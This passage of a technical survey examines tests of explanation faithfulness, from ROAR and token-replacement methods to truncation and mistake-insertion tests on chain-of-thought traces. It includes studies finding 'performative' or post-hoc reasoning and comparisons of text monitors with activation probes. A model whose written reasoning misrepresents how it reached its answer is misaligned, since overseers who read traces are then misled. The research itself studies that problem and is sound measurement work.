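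I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given input, the processed map contains no more information about the model than the original map. If processing improves the ROAR score, it can't be because the map describes the model better.

They construct a case with two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the label equals the first feature. The map ranks the first feature higher for half the models and the second higher for the other half. ROAR deletes the higher-ranked feature. A retrained classifier then gets 50% accuracy in the first half, where the first feature is gone, and 100% in the second, an average of 75%. Suppose processing makes every map rank the first feature higher. The maps then contain no information about the model, but accuracy falls to 50% for all the models, which counts as a better score.

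The example also shows that ROAR can penalize a faithful explanation of a bad model. If a model relies on the second feature, which has no connection to the label, the faithful map ranks that feature first. Deleting it does not lower a retrained classifier's accuracy, so ROAR gives the map a poor score.

To see whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred importance maps in two simple ways and reran ROAR on three image collections. One method lowered the average accuracy in 74 of 81 comparisons, and the other in 76. The comparisons share datasets and explanation methods, and many of the differences were small, but the direction was very consistent. The counts were 76 and 78 out of 81 on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to keep the shape of the deleted area from revealing the label.

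The likely reason is that blurring makes the deleted area more compact. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when a random 50% of pixels were deleted, but only 28.2% when one random rectangle covering half the picture was deleted. Neither deletion used any information about the model. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

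Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture. The advantage of these two methods may therefore come partly from the shape of what they remove. A random baseline that removes scattered pixels does not correct for this, so a tester should add one whose deletions are as compact as the explanation's. Song and colleagues worked only with images and leave open how far the bias extends to text.

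### The objection restated for a single model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but reject the usual reason, which is that they leave the cause of the drop unclear. They argue that for one trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the drop. The model might have responded differently if the altered text had been familiar, but it would then have been a different model, trained on different data.

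Their own objection is to the score's "social misalignment," Jacovi and Goldberg's term for when an explanation conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Someone who hears that a word was "important" to a model will normally take this to describe what the model learned from its data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends heavily on the model's prior (its leanings before it learns the task) and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

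One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token and subtracts the model's output for the mask from its output for the word. Because every input is one word long, the altered input is always a single mask token. But the mask never appeared in training, so the data did not teach the model how to respond to it.

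Suppose two copies of this model differ only in their random seed, and both assign "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Suppose also that the first copy assigns the mask token 0.90 and the second assigns it 0.20. The importance of "excellent" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues disagree with Hooker and colleagues less than it appears, since both want the score to reflect evidence that the model learned to use. Hase and colleagues are right that the effect of the replacement is a fact about the model, and the score is adequate for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on masked text. The problem arises when the tester treats that effect as the importance of the missing word. However, the argument doesn't establish how much the seed matters in ordinary texts, where most words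 remain, and Hase and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Five ways to replace a word

If the model has to stay as it is, the tester can at least pick the replacement that disturbs it least. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- Attention mask: the text stays the same length, but the network cannot draw on the removed tokens.
- Mask token: one mask token replaces each removed token.
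- Slice out: the remaining tokens close up, as in ERASER.
- Zero vector: the numerical representation of each removed token becomes a row of zeros.
- Marginalising: a second language model proposes likely words for the gaps, and the tester combines the classifier's predictions over several such fillings.

They trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models on each of SNLI and SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every replacement method removed tokens at random in the same proportions, so they took a difference in accuracy between methods as a sign that one method's replacements were more unfamiliar to the model than another's.

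The attention mask and the mask token were the two best methods. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, slicing out was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT. At least for these models, there are less disruptive methods than ERASER's deletion.

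Marginalising was often more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural-looking text. Some of the gap may come from the procedure, though. For the other four methods, the experimenters removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, but for marginalising, which is more than ten times slower, they removed only one set. A majority vote over ten partial versions of a text uses more of it than a prediction from one version.

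### Training the model for the test

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is counterfactual training, which gets the model used to missing tokens while it learns the task. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The copy may have lost the words that justified its label, but they argue that a well-trained model will learn to make a suitably cautious prediction from whatever remains.

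In tests with BERT on SNLI, counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training. It also almost erased the differences between replacement functions. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. A tester's choice of replacement therefore matters much less once the model has been trained on it.

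Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest drop was on the clinical-trial articles of Evidence Inference, from 58.81% to 57.35%, and accuracy on FEVER did not fall. These figures come from the best of ten trained models in each case, and the confidence intervals are wider than most of the differences.

Faithfulness scores changed much more. Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each text and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of these selections was 55.78 points with ordinary models and 31.62 with counterfactually trained ones. On SNLI, sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38 with counterfactual training. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to get, because it is easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

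Part of the change may have another cause. A model trained on texts with words randomly removed can't depend on any one word being present, so it may learn to spread its reliance over more words. Edin and colleagues showed with linear models that this lowers comprehensiveness even when the explanation is perfect. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so a lower score after counterfactual training isn't necessarily more accurate.

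The training copies also don't fully match the test inputs, because they are missing random words rather than the words an explanation picked out. Training on real explanations would take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model, and the explanations would keep changing as the model learned. When Hase and colleagues tried it on a limited scale, the scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which suggested to them that this training made the models less robust than random deletion did.

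### Choosing a remedy

Recursive ROAR can show which explanation method suits a type of model if there is enough compute to train the model dozens of times. Otherwise, a tester can use EVAL-X, which trains one separate evaluation model on altered inputs. This takes less compute, but Hase and colleagues object that the evaluation model may not use the same evidence as the model people rely on. Neither approach can certify an individual explanation.

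Counterfactual training lets developers test the same model that is in use, but they have to decide on it before deployment. Applying it to an existing model afterwards produces a new model, and the scores then apply to that model instead of the original.

Bhalla and colleagues try to keep that difference small. Their method copies the existing image classifier and then alternates between two steps. It looks for the smallest part of each picture that preserves the output, then adjusts the copy so that erasing the rest has less effect, with a penalty for departing from the original's predictions. They prove that the method can recover exactly the informative part of the input, but only if the classifier is ideal and that part contains no redundancy. The proof does not apply to the film review, where the score and the praise both point to the label.

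Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, leave the model alone and give less weight to strange inputs. A separate network measures how closely an altered picture resembles a known class. The weight is:

s = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey)

Here h is the resemblance of the altered picture, h_original that of the intact picture and h_grey that of a completely grey one. The weight s stays between 0 and 1. If h is 0.6, h_original is 0.8 and h_grey is 0.3, then s is 0.6, and a prediction with probability 0.90 counts as 0.54. This needs no change to the model, but any error in the second network now affects the result. Pictures with a lot missing will also tend to count for little, even when the tester wants to know how the model responds to them.

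For a fixed text classifier, the easiest precaution is to run the test twice, once with the attention mask and once with the mask token, and compare each result with random deletions of the same size and compactness. If the explanations rank differently in the two tests, the ranking depends on the replacement as well as on the missing words. Testers of large language models usually have to rely on such comparisons because they can seldom retrain the model. When they cut short or rewrite a reasoning trace, a drop may likewise come from unfamiliar input rather than lost evidence.

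## Truncating a chain of thought and asking for the answer

Early answering is the simplest removal test for a reasoning trace. The tester cuts the trace off after some step, asks the model for its final answer, and checks whether that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 for traces of about four sentences, and by 2026 researchers were applying it to traces of several thousand tokens.

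### Descent from the older tests

Early answering has the same design as the ERASER tests, but nothing in the paper by Lanham and colleagues indicates that they adapted the older tests. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness but don't cite ERASER, ROAR or the paper by Hase and colleagues. Their summary score, the area over the curve, closely resembles the area over the perturbation curve of Samek and colleagues, whom they don't cite either.

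The nearer sources are about language models. One is Lanham's August 2022 post *Externalized reasoning oversight*, which proposes, as a research direction for alignment, overseeing the reasoning that models write out. The 2023 paper refers readers to this post for more on post-hoc reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning matters for oversight because people who oversee a model by reading its trace gain little if the trace had no effect on the answer.

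Gao (2023) applied Shapley values to reasoning traces. The Shapley value of a piece of text is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that piece is added to each possible combination of the other pieces, so this is also a removal method. Lanham and colleagues report that Gao found some tokens in a trace mattered much more than others, and they describe their own tests as needing less computation. For a trace of ten sentences, an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output on 1,024 combinations of sentences, while early answering needs 11 answers.

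They also wanted evidence from ordinary questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had shown that a model could follow a bias planted in its prompt while giving a different reason in its trace, but this left open whether traces are ever faithful without a planted bias.

### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues tested a language model with 175 billion parameters, trained with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help:

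- AQuA: algebra word problems.
- LogiQA: logic questions from China's civil-service exam.
- MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects.
- HellaSwag: choosing the best continuation of a text.
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions.
- OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and ARC Easy: school science questions.

The model wrote 100 traces for each question, sampled with enough randomness to make them differ. The experimenters split each trace into sentences, and 89% of the traces had between three and six. A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 versions: an empty trace, the first sentence, the first two, and so on up to the full trace. After each version, the experimenters added the same request for the single most likely answer. They then calculated, for each cut, how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace, whether or not that answer was correct.

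The television trace has four sentences. The first two each give a percentage, the third does the multiplication, and the fourth names option D. If the model picks D with an empty trace, it didn't need any of these sentences. If it picks D only when the trace includes the third sentence, its answer depends on the multiplication, or at least on the result being in the trace.

### Reducing the curve to one number

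Plotting agreement against the share of the trace kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between this curve and the 100% line, so a higher AOC means the answer depends more on the trace.

Suppose a model's traces are four sentences long, and its answer matches the full-trace answer 40% of the time when the tester keeps no sentences, 50% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives four strips with average heights of 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Each strip is a quarter of the total width, so the area under the curve is 0.70 and the AOC is 0.30.

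Lanham and colleagues calculate an AOC for each trace length and average them, weighting each length by its share of the traces. They do not say exactly how they calculate the area, and the method affects the result. In the example, averaging the shortfall over the four cuts would give 0.375 instead of 0.30. This makes new figures hard to compare with theirs, the same problem as with the divisor in AOPC.

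Curves with different shapes can also have the same AOC. Agreement of 20%, 20%, 100%, 100% and 100% gives 0.30, the same as the earlier example. Here all of the increase comes at the second sentence, whereas every sentence in the earlier example contributed something. Testers should therefore publish the curve with the score.

The scale also does not reach 1. On questions with five options, a model that guessed at random until it had seen the last of four sentences would still match its final answer about 20% of the time before then. Its AOC would be 0.70 by the trapezoid rule, although its answer depended entirely on the trace. With four options, the limit would be about 0.66. As with the linear models of Edin and colleagues, a score needs to be compared with the highest possible score.

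### Results on eight tasks

These are the AOC scores that Lanham and colleagues obtained, with the model's accuracy when it answered with and without a trace:

| Task | AOC | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
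| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.77 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. On AQuA, agreement also stayed low until the last two sentences, which suggests the model was still working out the answer late in the trace.

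Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much a trace affects the answer, as measured by AOC, and how much it improves accuracy. The linear correlation over all eight tasks is about 0.7, but this is due to AQuA alone, and without AQuA it is about −0.1. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC but gains only one point, and on HellaSwag the trace made the model less accurate.

A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy, because it can turn wrong answers into right ones and right ones into wrong ones at similar rates. The AOC counts changes in both directions, while the gain in accuracy is only the difference between them. A gain in accuracy therefore can't substitute for a faithfulness test, and the absence of a gain doesn't prove that the answers didn't depend on the trace.

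AOC follows the column for accuracy without a trace much more closely. It falls as that accuracy rises, with TruthfulQA the only task out of order. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its trace more when it can't do the task without one.

### One cut, two scores

Early answering has a simple relation to the two ERASER scores, although neither name appears in the 2023 paper. Let q be the question and t the full trace. A cut divides t into a kept part k and a deleted part d. Let m be the probability that the model gives its full-trace answer. Then:

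sufficiency of k = m(q, t) − m(q, k)

comprehensiveness of d = m(q, t) − m(q, t without d)

Removing d from t leaves k, so the two scores are equal. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when the tester deletes the second half of a trace, the first half's sufficiency score and the second half's comprehensiveness score are both 0.45.

The same identity holds in ERASER for any division of a text. But ERASER tests each rationale with two altered inputs, while early answering uses only one. Early answering measures whether the beginning of the trace is enough and whether the ending is necessary. It doesn't measure whether the beginning is necessary, because that would require deleting the opening sentences and keeping the later ones.

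A small fall counts in favor of the kept part and against the deleted part. If the model already answers D after the third sentence of the television trace, DeYoung and colleagues would count the first three sentences as a good rationale. In early answering, the same result lowers the AOC and counts as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Both readings are correct, since the fourth sentence only names the option. But AOC averages over all the cuts, so a trace that reaches its result early and then restates it scores lower than one that reaches the same result in its last line.

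Agreement at zero sentences is easier to interpret. There the deleted part is the whole trace, and the test becomes the question-only control.

### Measuring the fall in log-probability

Counting changed answers misses changes in confidence. In *LIFT*, a method for training models to rely on their reasoning, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a graded version of truncation. For a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ and final answer a, the score for cutting just before step i is:

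sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If the answer has a probability of 0.95 after the full trace and 0.50 after the cut, the score is ln(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. If the probability after the cut is only 0.05, the score is 2.94. Swaroop and colleagues take a high score to mean that the model needs the reasoning from step i onward, and a low score to mean that the earlier steps already determine the answer.

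They applied it to three models with four to eight billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, fine-tuned only for accuracy, the average score was 3.95 on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and 0.21 on StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require combining several facts). A score of 3.95 means the answer became about 52 times less likely, and 0.21 means it became about 1.2 times less likely. The other two models showed the same pattern.

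Part of this gap may come from the form of the answers. A model guessing at a yes/no question can still give the right word a probability of 0.50, so losing the whole trace may lower the log-probability by only about 0.69, while the right number in a word problem can become almost impossible to guess. Log scores, like AOC, are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different kinds of answers.

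After training with *LIFT*, Mistral-7B scored 5.32 on GSM8K and 0.64 on StrategyQA. The training data contained edited traces but no truncated ones, so the rise in the truncation score is some evidence that the model had not just learned to respond to one kind of edit. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 41%, compared with 50% for the version trained only for accuracy.

### Forced answers on long traces

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to reason at length before answering. These models write their traces in a separate section that ends with a special marker. To force an answer, the tester cuts the trace short, inserts the marker and adds the opening words of an answer, which the model then has to complete.

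Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, truncated each trace after every sentence and asked for the answer. They used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each trace gives a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. They counted the tokens the model wrote after the last change of answer in the sequence.

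For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results varied greatly by task. The answer never changed in 97.7% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool from a list, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, and 19.4% of mathematics problems. The trace therefore changed the answer at some point in about four out of five mathematics problems.

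The headline figures also depend on how one treats brief changes of answer. A model often switches to another answer for a sentence or two and then switches back, about twice per trace for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and accept a new answer only when it has lasted for k sentences in a row. Averaged over their four tasks, Qwen3-4B produces about 756 tokens after the last change with this smoothing and about 549 without it, so the 760-token figure evidently comes from the smoothed sequences.

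If k is 3, smoothing discards any change of answer in the last two sentences, because too few sentences remain for the new answer to last long enough. A model that found its answer at the end would appear to have settled on a different one much earlier. The unsmoothed figures are safer to quote and are still large. On multiple-choice questions, 35.7% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning came after the last change.

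The mathematics results raise another measurement problem, because Datta and colleagues record only the most likely next token as the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem whose final answer was 49. Qwen3-14B's forced answers at earlier cuts included 420, 406 and 40, which all begin with the token "4", so checking only the first token would make the answer look settled before it was. Scalena and colleagues compare complete answers and discard traces where different answers share a first token, which happened in about 9% of cases.

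### How suddenly the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues wanted to find the sentence that settles the answer. They forced answers after every sentence from Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, then:

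Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. Every trace has one, even if confidence rises gradually, so finding it does not prove that the answer settled suddenly. The size of the largest rise is better evidence. In 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS-20B, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Before the boundary, the models often gave other answers with fairly high confidence and later dropped them. On one mathematics set, GPT-OSS-20B's traces were more than twice as long when they contained a dropped answer. This part of the trace looks like a search for the answer. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level with no trace and its level with the full trace.

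The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in many of Gemma's results, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the boundary's position more than task difficulty does.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about difficulty. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace: the forced answer, a probe, and a monitor. The probe was a small classifier they trained to read the answer from the model's internal activations. The monitor was a second language model that read the partial trace and judged which answer, if any, the first model was going to give. The main models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B.

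On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified this as the difference between the rates at which two methods' accuracies rise over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the forced answer and the monitor was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two datasets differed less, at 0.334 and 0.185.

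They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but the text does not show it. Some of the gap may arise because the monitor was instructed to return no prediction when in doubt. A monitor allowed to guess might have closed the gap sooner. The instructions are less able to explain the large difference between the two sets of questions, because they were the same for both.

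The disagreement over difficulty probably comes from the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These exclusions removed most of the easy questions that produced the gap on MMLU-Redux. Their boundary therefore describes traces that the model needed, while Boppana and colleagues also counted traces that it didn't need. Measuring how often a model's reasoning is post-hoc requires including the easy questions.

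### Why later text can still be genuine

Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90%. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's reading. This is good evidence that the model was less uncertain than the trace implies, but it isn't evidence that the trace's statements about the four options are false. The model could also have reached its answer through the same considerations that it later wrote down.

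Another of their examples shows that the text after a confident answer can still change it. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first pointed to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The answer would have looked settled if the trace had ended a few steps before step 38. At that step, the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

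Datta and colleagues can identify the last change of answer only in hindsight, so by definition the text after it leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model reaches an answer and then makes three independent checks, each with a 10% chance of finding an error. In about 73% of traces, none of the checks finds an error, so the forced answers would stay the same throughout. The method would then class the checks as explanation written after the decision, even though each could have changed the answer. To find out whether a check is real, the tester has to see what happens when there is an error to find.

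Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty in the model. Boppana and colleagues examined 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux and found 215 in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. In these traces, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation less than half as often as in the others (0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045). They also tested whether these remarks occurred close to shifts in the probe's confidence, but the results varied with the model, the dataset and the window size.

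Forced answering can also make an answer look more settled than it was. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added words push the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating. The forced answer is what the model would say if it had to stop, even if it hadn't finished reasoning. They also warn against treating the text after the boundary as useless. That text might adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions or have served some purpose during training, and a test of the final answer alone would detect none of these.

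Their own follow-up experiment shows that later text can still affect the answer. They took GPT-OSS-20B's traces on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and changed some of the numbers by 1 to 5. When they cut the traces at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers that remained, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the text before the boundary intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. They take the difference as confirmation that the reasoning before the boundary determines the answer.

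The comparison isn't quite even, because the model still had the intact first part in one condition but had no intact second part in the other. The model didn't need the text after the boundary, since deleting it entirely had left the answer unchanged, but altering half of the numbers in that text still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

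## Corrupting a chain of thought with mistakes, paraphrases and filler text

Early answering deletes the end of a trace. In their other three tests, Lanham and colleagues instead replace some or all of the trace with a mistake, a paraphrase or a row of dots. Each replacement checks for a different fault, so the scoring differs.

| Test | Replacement | What the model does next | Score | Suspected fault |
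|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake insertion | One sentence, rewritten to contain an error | Writes the rest of the trace, then answers | Agreement with the original answer | The model had its answer before it reasoned |
| Paraphrase | The opening sentences, reworded | Writes the rest of the trace, then answers | Accuracy | The wording carries hidden information |
| Filler | Dots in place of the whole trace | Answers at once | Accuracy | The extra tokens allow reasoning that the text doesn't show |

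### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues used a second model to write the mistakes, a pretrained language model without the assistant training that the tested model had received. They gave it the question, one sentence from the trace and three worked examples, and asked for a new version of the sentence, at most 30 tokens long, with at least one mistake. They then replaced the original sentence with the wrong version, deleted everything after it and had the tested model write the rest of the trace. They asked that model for its answer and checked whether it matched the original one.

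In the television question, the model originally took 24% of 30% and chose option D, 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. Continuing from there, the model calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. The changed answer counts as evidence that the model used its trace.

Lanham and colleagues observe that when the reasoning leads to a figure that isn't on the list, the model often picks the nearest option, and they cite this example. But 7.2% is nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the nearest option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have counted the answer as unchanged even though the mistake had determined every later step. With multiple-choice questions, it therefore helps to record both the result the model reaches in its trace and the option it picks.

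The experimenters estimated that the procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the new sentences may not have contained one. If an edit was harmless, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. A real error can also be irrelevant to the answer. To address this, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked by hand that each error they planted would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward.

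The area over the curve (AOC), which rises as the answer depends more on the trace, was higher than in the early-answering test on all eight tasks. It was 0.52 on AQuA, against 0.44 for early answering, and 0.07 on ARC Easy, against 0.02. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, at 0.23 against 0.12. The order of the tasks hardly changed, though HellaSwag moved above MMLU.

Part of the gap probably arises because a truncated trace is usually correct up to where it stops, while a false sentence points the model towards a wrong answer. The scoring may also contribute, because the early-answering curve always ends at 100%, whereas a mistake in the last sentence can still change the answer.

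### The missing control for regeneration

Lanham and colleagues sampled their traces with some randomness, so the same model can reach different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers D in 70% of its traces and A in the other 30%. Two independent traces then give the same answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the experimenters replaced the first sentence with a harmless one and let the model write the rest, they could expect the answer to change in about 42% of cases.

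To find the effect of the mistake, a tester should also cut the trace at the same point, keep the original sentence and have the model write the rest again. The effect is then the difference:

effect of the mistake = agreement after the original sentence − agreement after the mistaken sentence

If agreement is 58% with the original sentence and 35% with the mistaken one, the mistake accounts for 23 points of disagreement, not 65. Lanham and colleagues describe no such control for mistake insertion, and the need for one is an inference from how the test works. They do plot something similar for the paraphrase test, showing how often two independent traces lead to the same answer. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the higher AOC comes from regeneration. The problem should be worst on tasks such as AQuA, where the model was right only 43% of the time and its answers probably varied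 a lot.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine openly available reasoning models at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, then had each model continue eight times. A different model added a wrong step in one condition and a correct step in another. In both, the reasoning model had to generate a new continuation after a step it didn't write, so a difference between the results is more likely to come from the error.

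The comparison with correct steps is needed to interpret their figures on trace length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces 390% longer than the originals after a wrong step and 404% longer after a correct one, so the increase is explained by the interruption rather than the error. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, traces grew by 10% after a wrong step and 1% after a correct one, so most of the extra length does seem to come from dealing with the error.

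### When the model repairs the mistake

Suppose the model in the television example had written that the question gives 24%, not 20%, and had gone on to get 7.2%. It would still have answered D, and the test would have counted this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, even though the model must have made some use of the mistaken sentence to correct it. If the model had instead written "20%" and then "7.2%" with no comment, the score would have been the same, but there would have been more reason to think that the answer came from somewhere other than the trace.

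Yee and colleagues separate these two outcomes. They call a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error, and unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without doing so in the text. They define faithfulness by whether the text gives a valid argument for the answer, which is not quite the same as whether it reflects what produced the answer. The distinction captures information that AOC discards, though an unfaithful recovery can still leave unclear how much of the remaining trace the model used.

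They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on arithmetic word problems and classified the responses by hand because they couldn't get a language model to do it accurately. In one experiment, they raised a number in the trace by either 1 or 101. All three models recovered more often from the larger error. With that error, GPT-4 made more explicit corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 mostly made more silent ones. A mistake-insertion test with larger errors would therefore give all three models a lower AOC, but the lower score would mean something different for GPT-4 than for the other two.

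How often GPT-4 recovered also depended on the type of mistake. It recovered most often when the error was in a number that appeared correctly earlier, less often when it was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice in the trace. The change from 24% to 20% in the television example is the first type, since the correct figure is still in the question. Announced corrections followed this pattern closely, while the type of mistake had a smaller effect on silent ones.

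How a model handles planted errors may not show how it handles its own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for "restoration errors", where a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it later. The search found none except when the model had probably seen the question during training. Silent recovery from an inserted mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model's unedited traces conceal corrections.

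Repairs are much more common in models trained to reason at length. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved, and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. Most models came close to a perfect score with every kind of edit, although edits near the start lowered scores more. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

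These models often express doubt just after an edit. Given a false rule about multiplying by nine, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the problem. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then concluded that the step was right. An automatic classifier found doubt in 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces. The share rose after edits and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. Mistake insertion would give such models a low AOC, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that they don't read their traces.

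Training can reverse the score. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write misleading passages into correct traces and to solve the problems despite those passages. They rewarded the solver only for a correct final answer and also trained it to imitate short corrections that the model itself had written. For the evaluation, they took arithmetic problems that the model had solved in all four attempts, cut a correct trace at one of four points and replaced roughly the next tenth of it with a misleading passage written by GPT-5.

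Before this training, Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer on 14.7% of the corrupted traces, and afterwards on 98.7%. The original answers were all correct, so an agreement test would have found about 85% of answers changed before training and about 1% after. The model probably kept its answers because it had become better at checking the text, although such a drop would usually be read as a sign that it had stopped relying on its trace. On a separate benchmark of worked solutions, the share in which it found the first wrong step and explained the error rose from 18.2% to 95.1%. The experiment can't rule out that the model also learned to skip suspicious passages, since the reward depended only on the final answer.

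Who writes the mistake can change the result as much as which model is tested. Both studies tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues found that the model got 12.4% of answers right when GPT-5 wrote misleading passages. In the other study, the model was robust on 65.3% of problems after edits made 30% of the way through the chain of thought. The studies also used different problems and scoring, and the second figure evidently includes harmless edits, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the writer alone. Comparisons between models should at least use the same writer, instructions and insertion length.

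### When the model really does ignore the mistake

Lanham and colleagues' interpretation of an unchanged answer can still be correct. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations. One copy learned to write the current equation after every operation, while another learned to list only the operations. During the test, they sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one.

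For example, the model has to solve −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. It subtracts 10 from both sides, leaving −4(2x + 13) = −132. The experimenters then insert "add 5 to both sides". This valid step doesn't change the solution, but a model that follows its own steps now has to undo it. The copy that writes out its equations gets −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127, subtracts the 5 and goes on to find x = 10.

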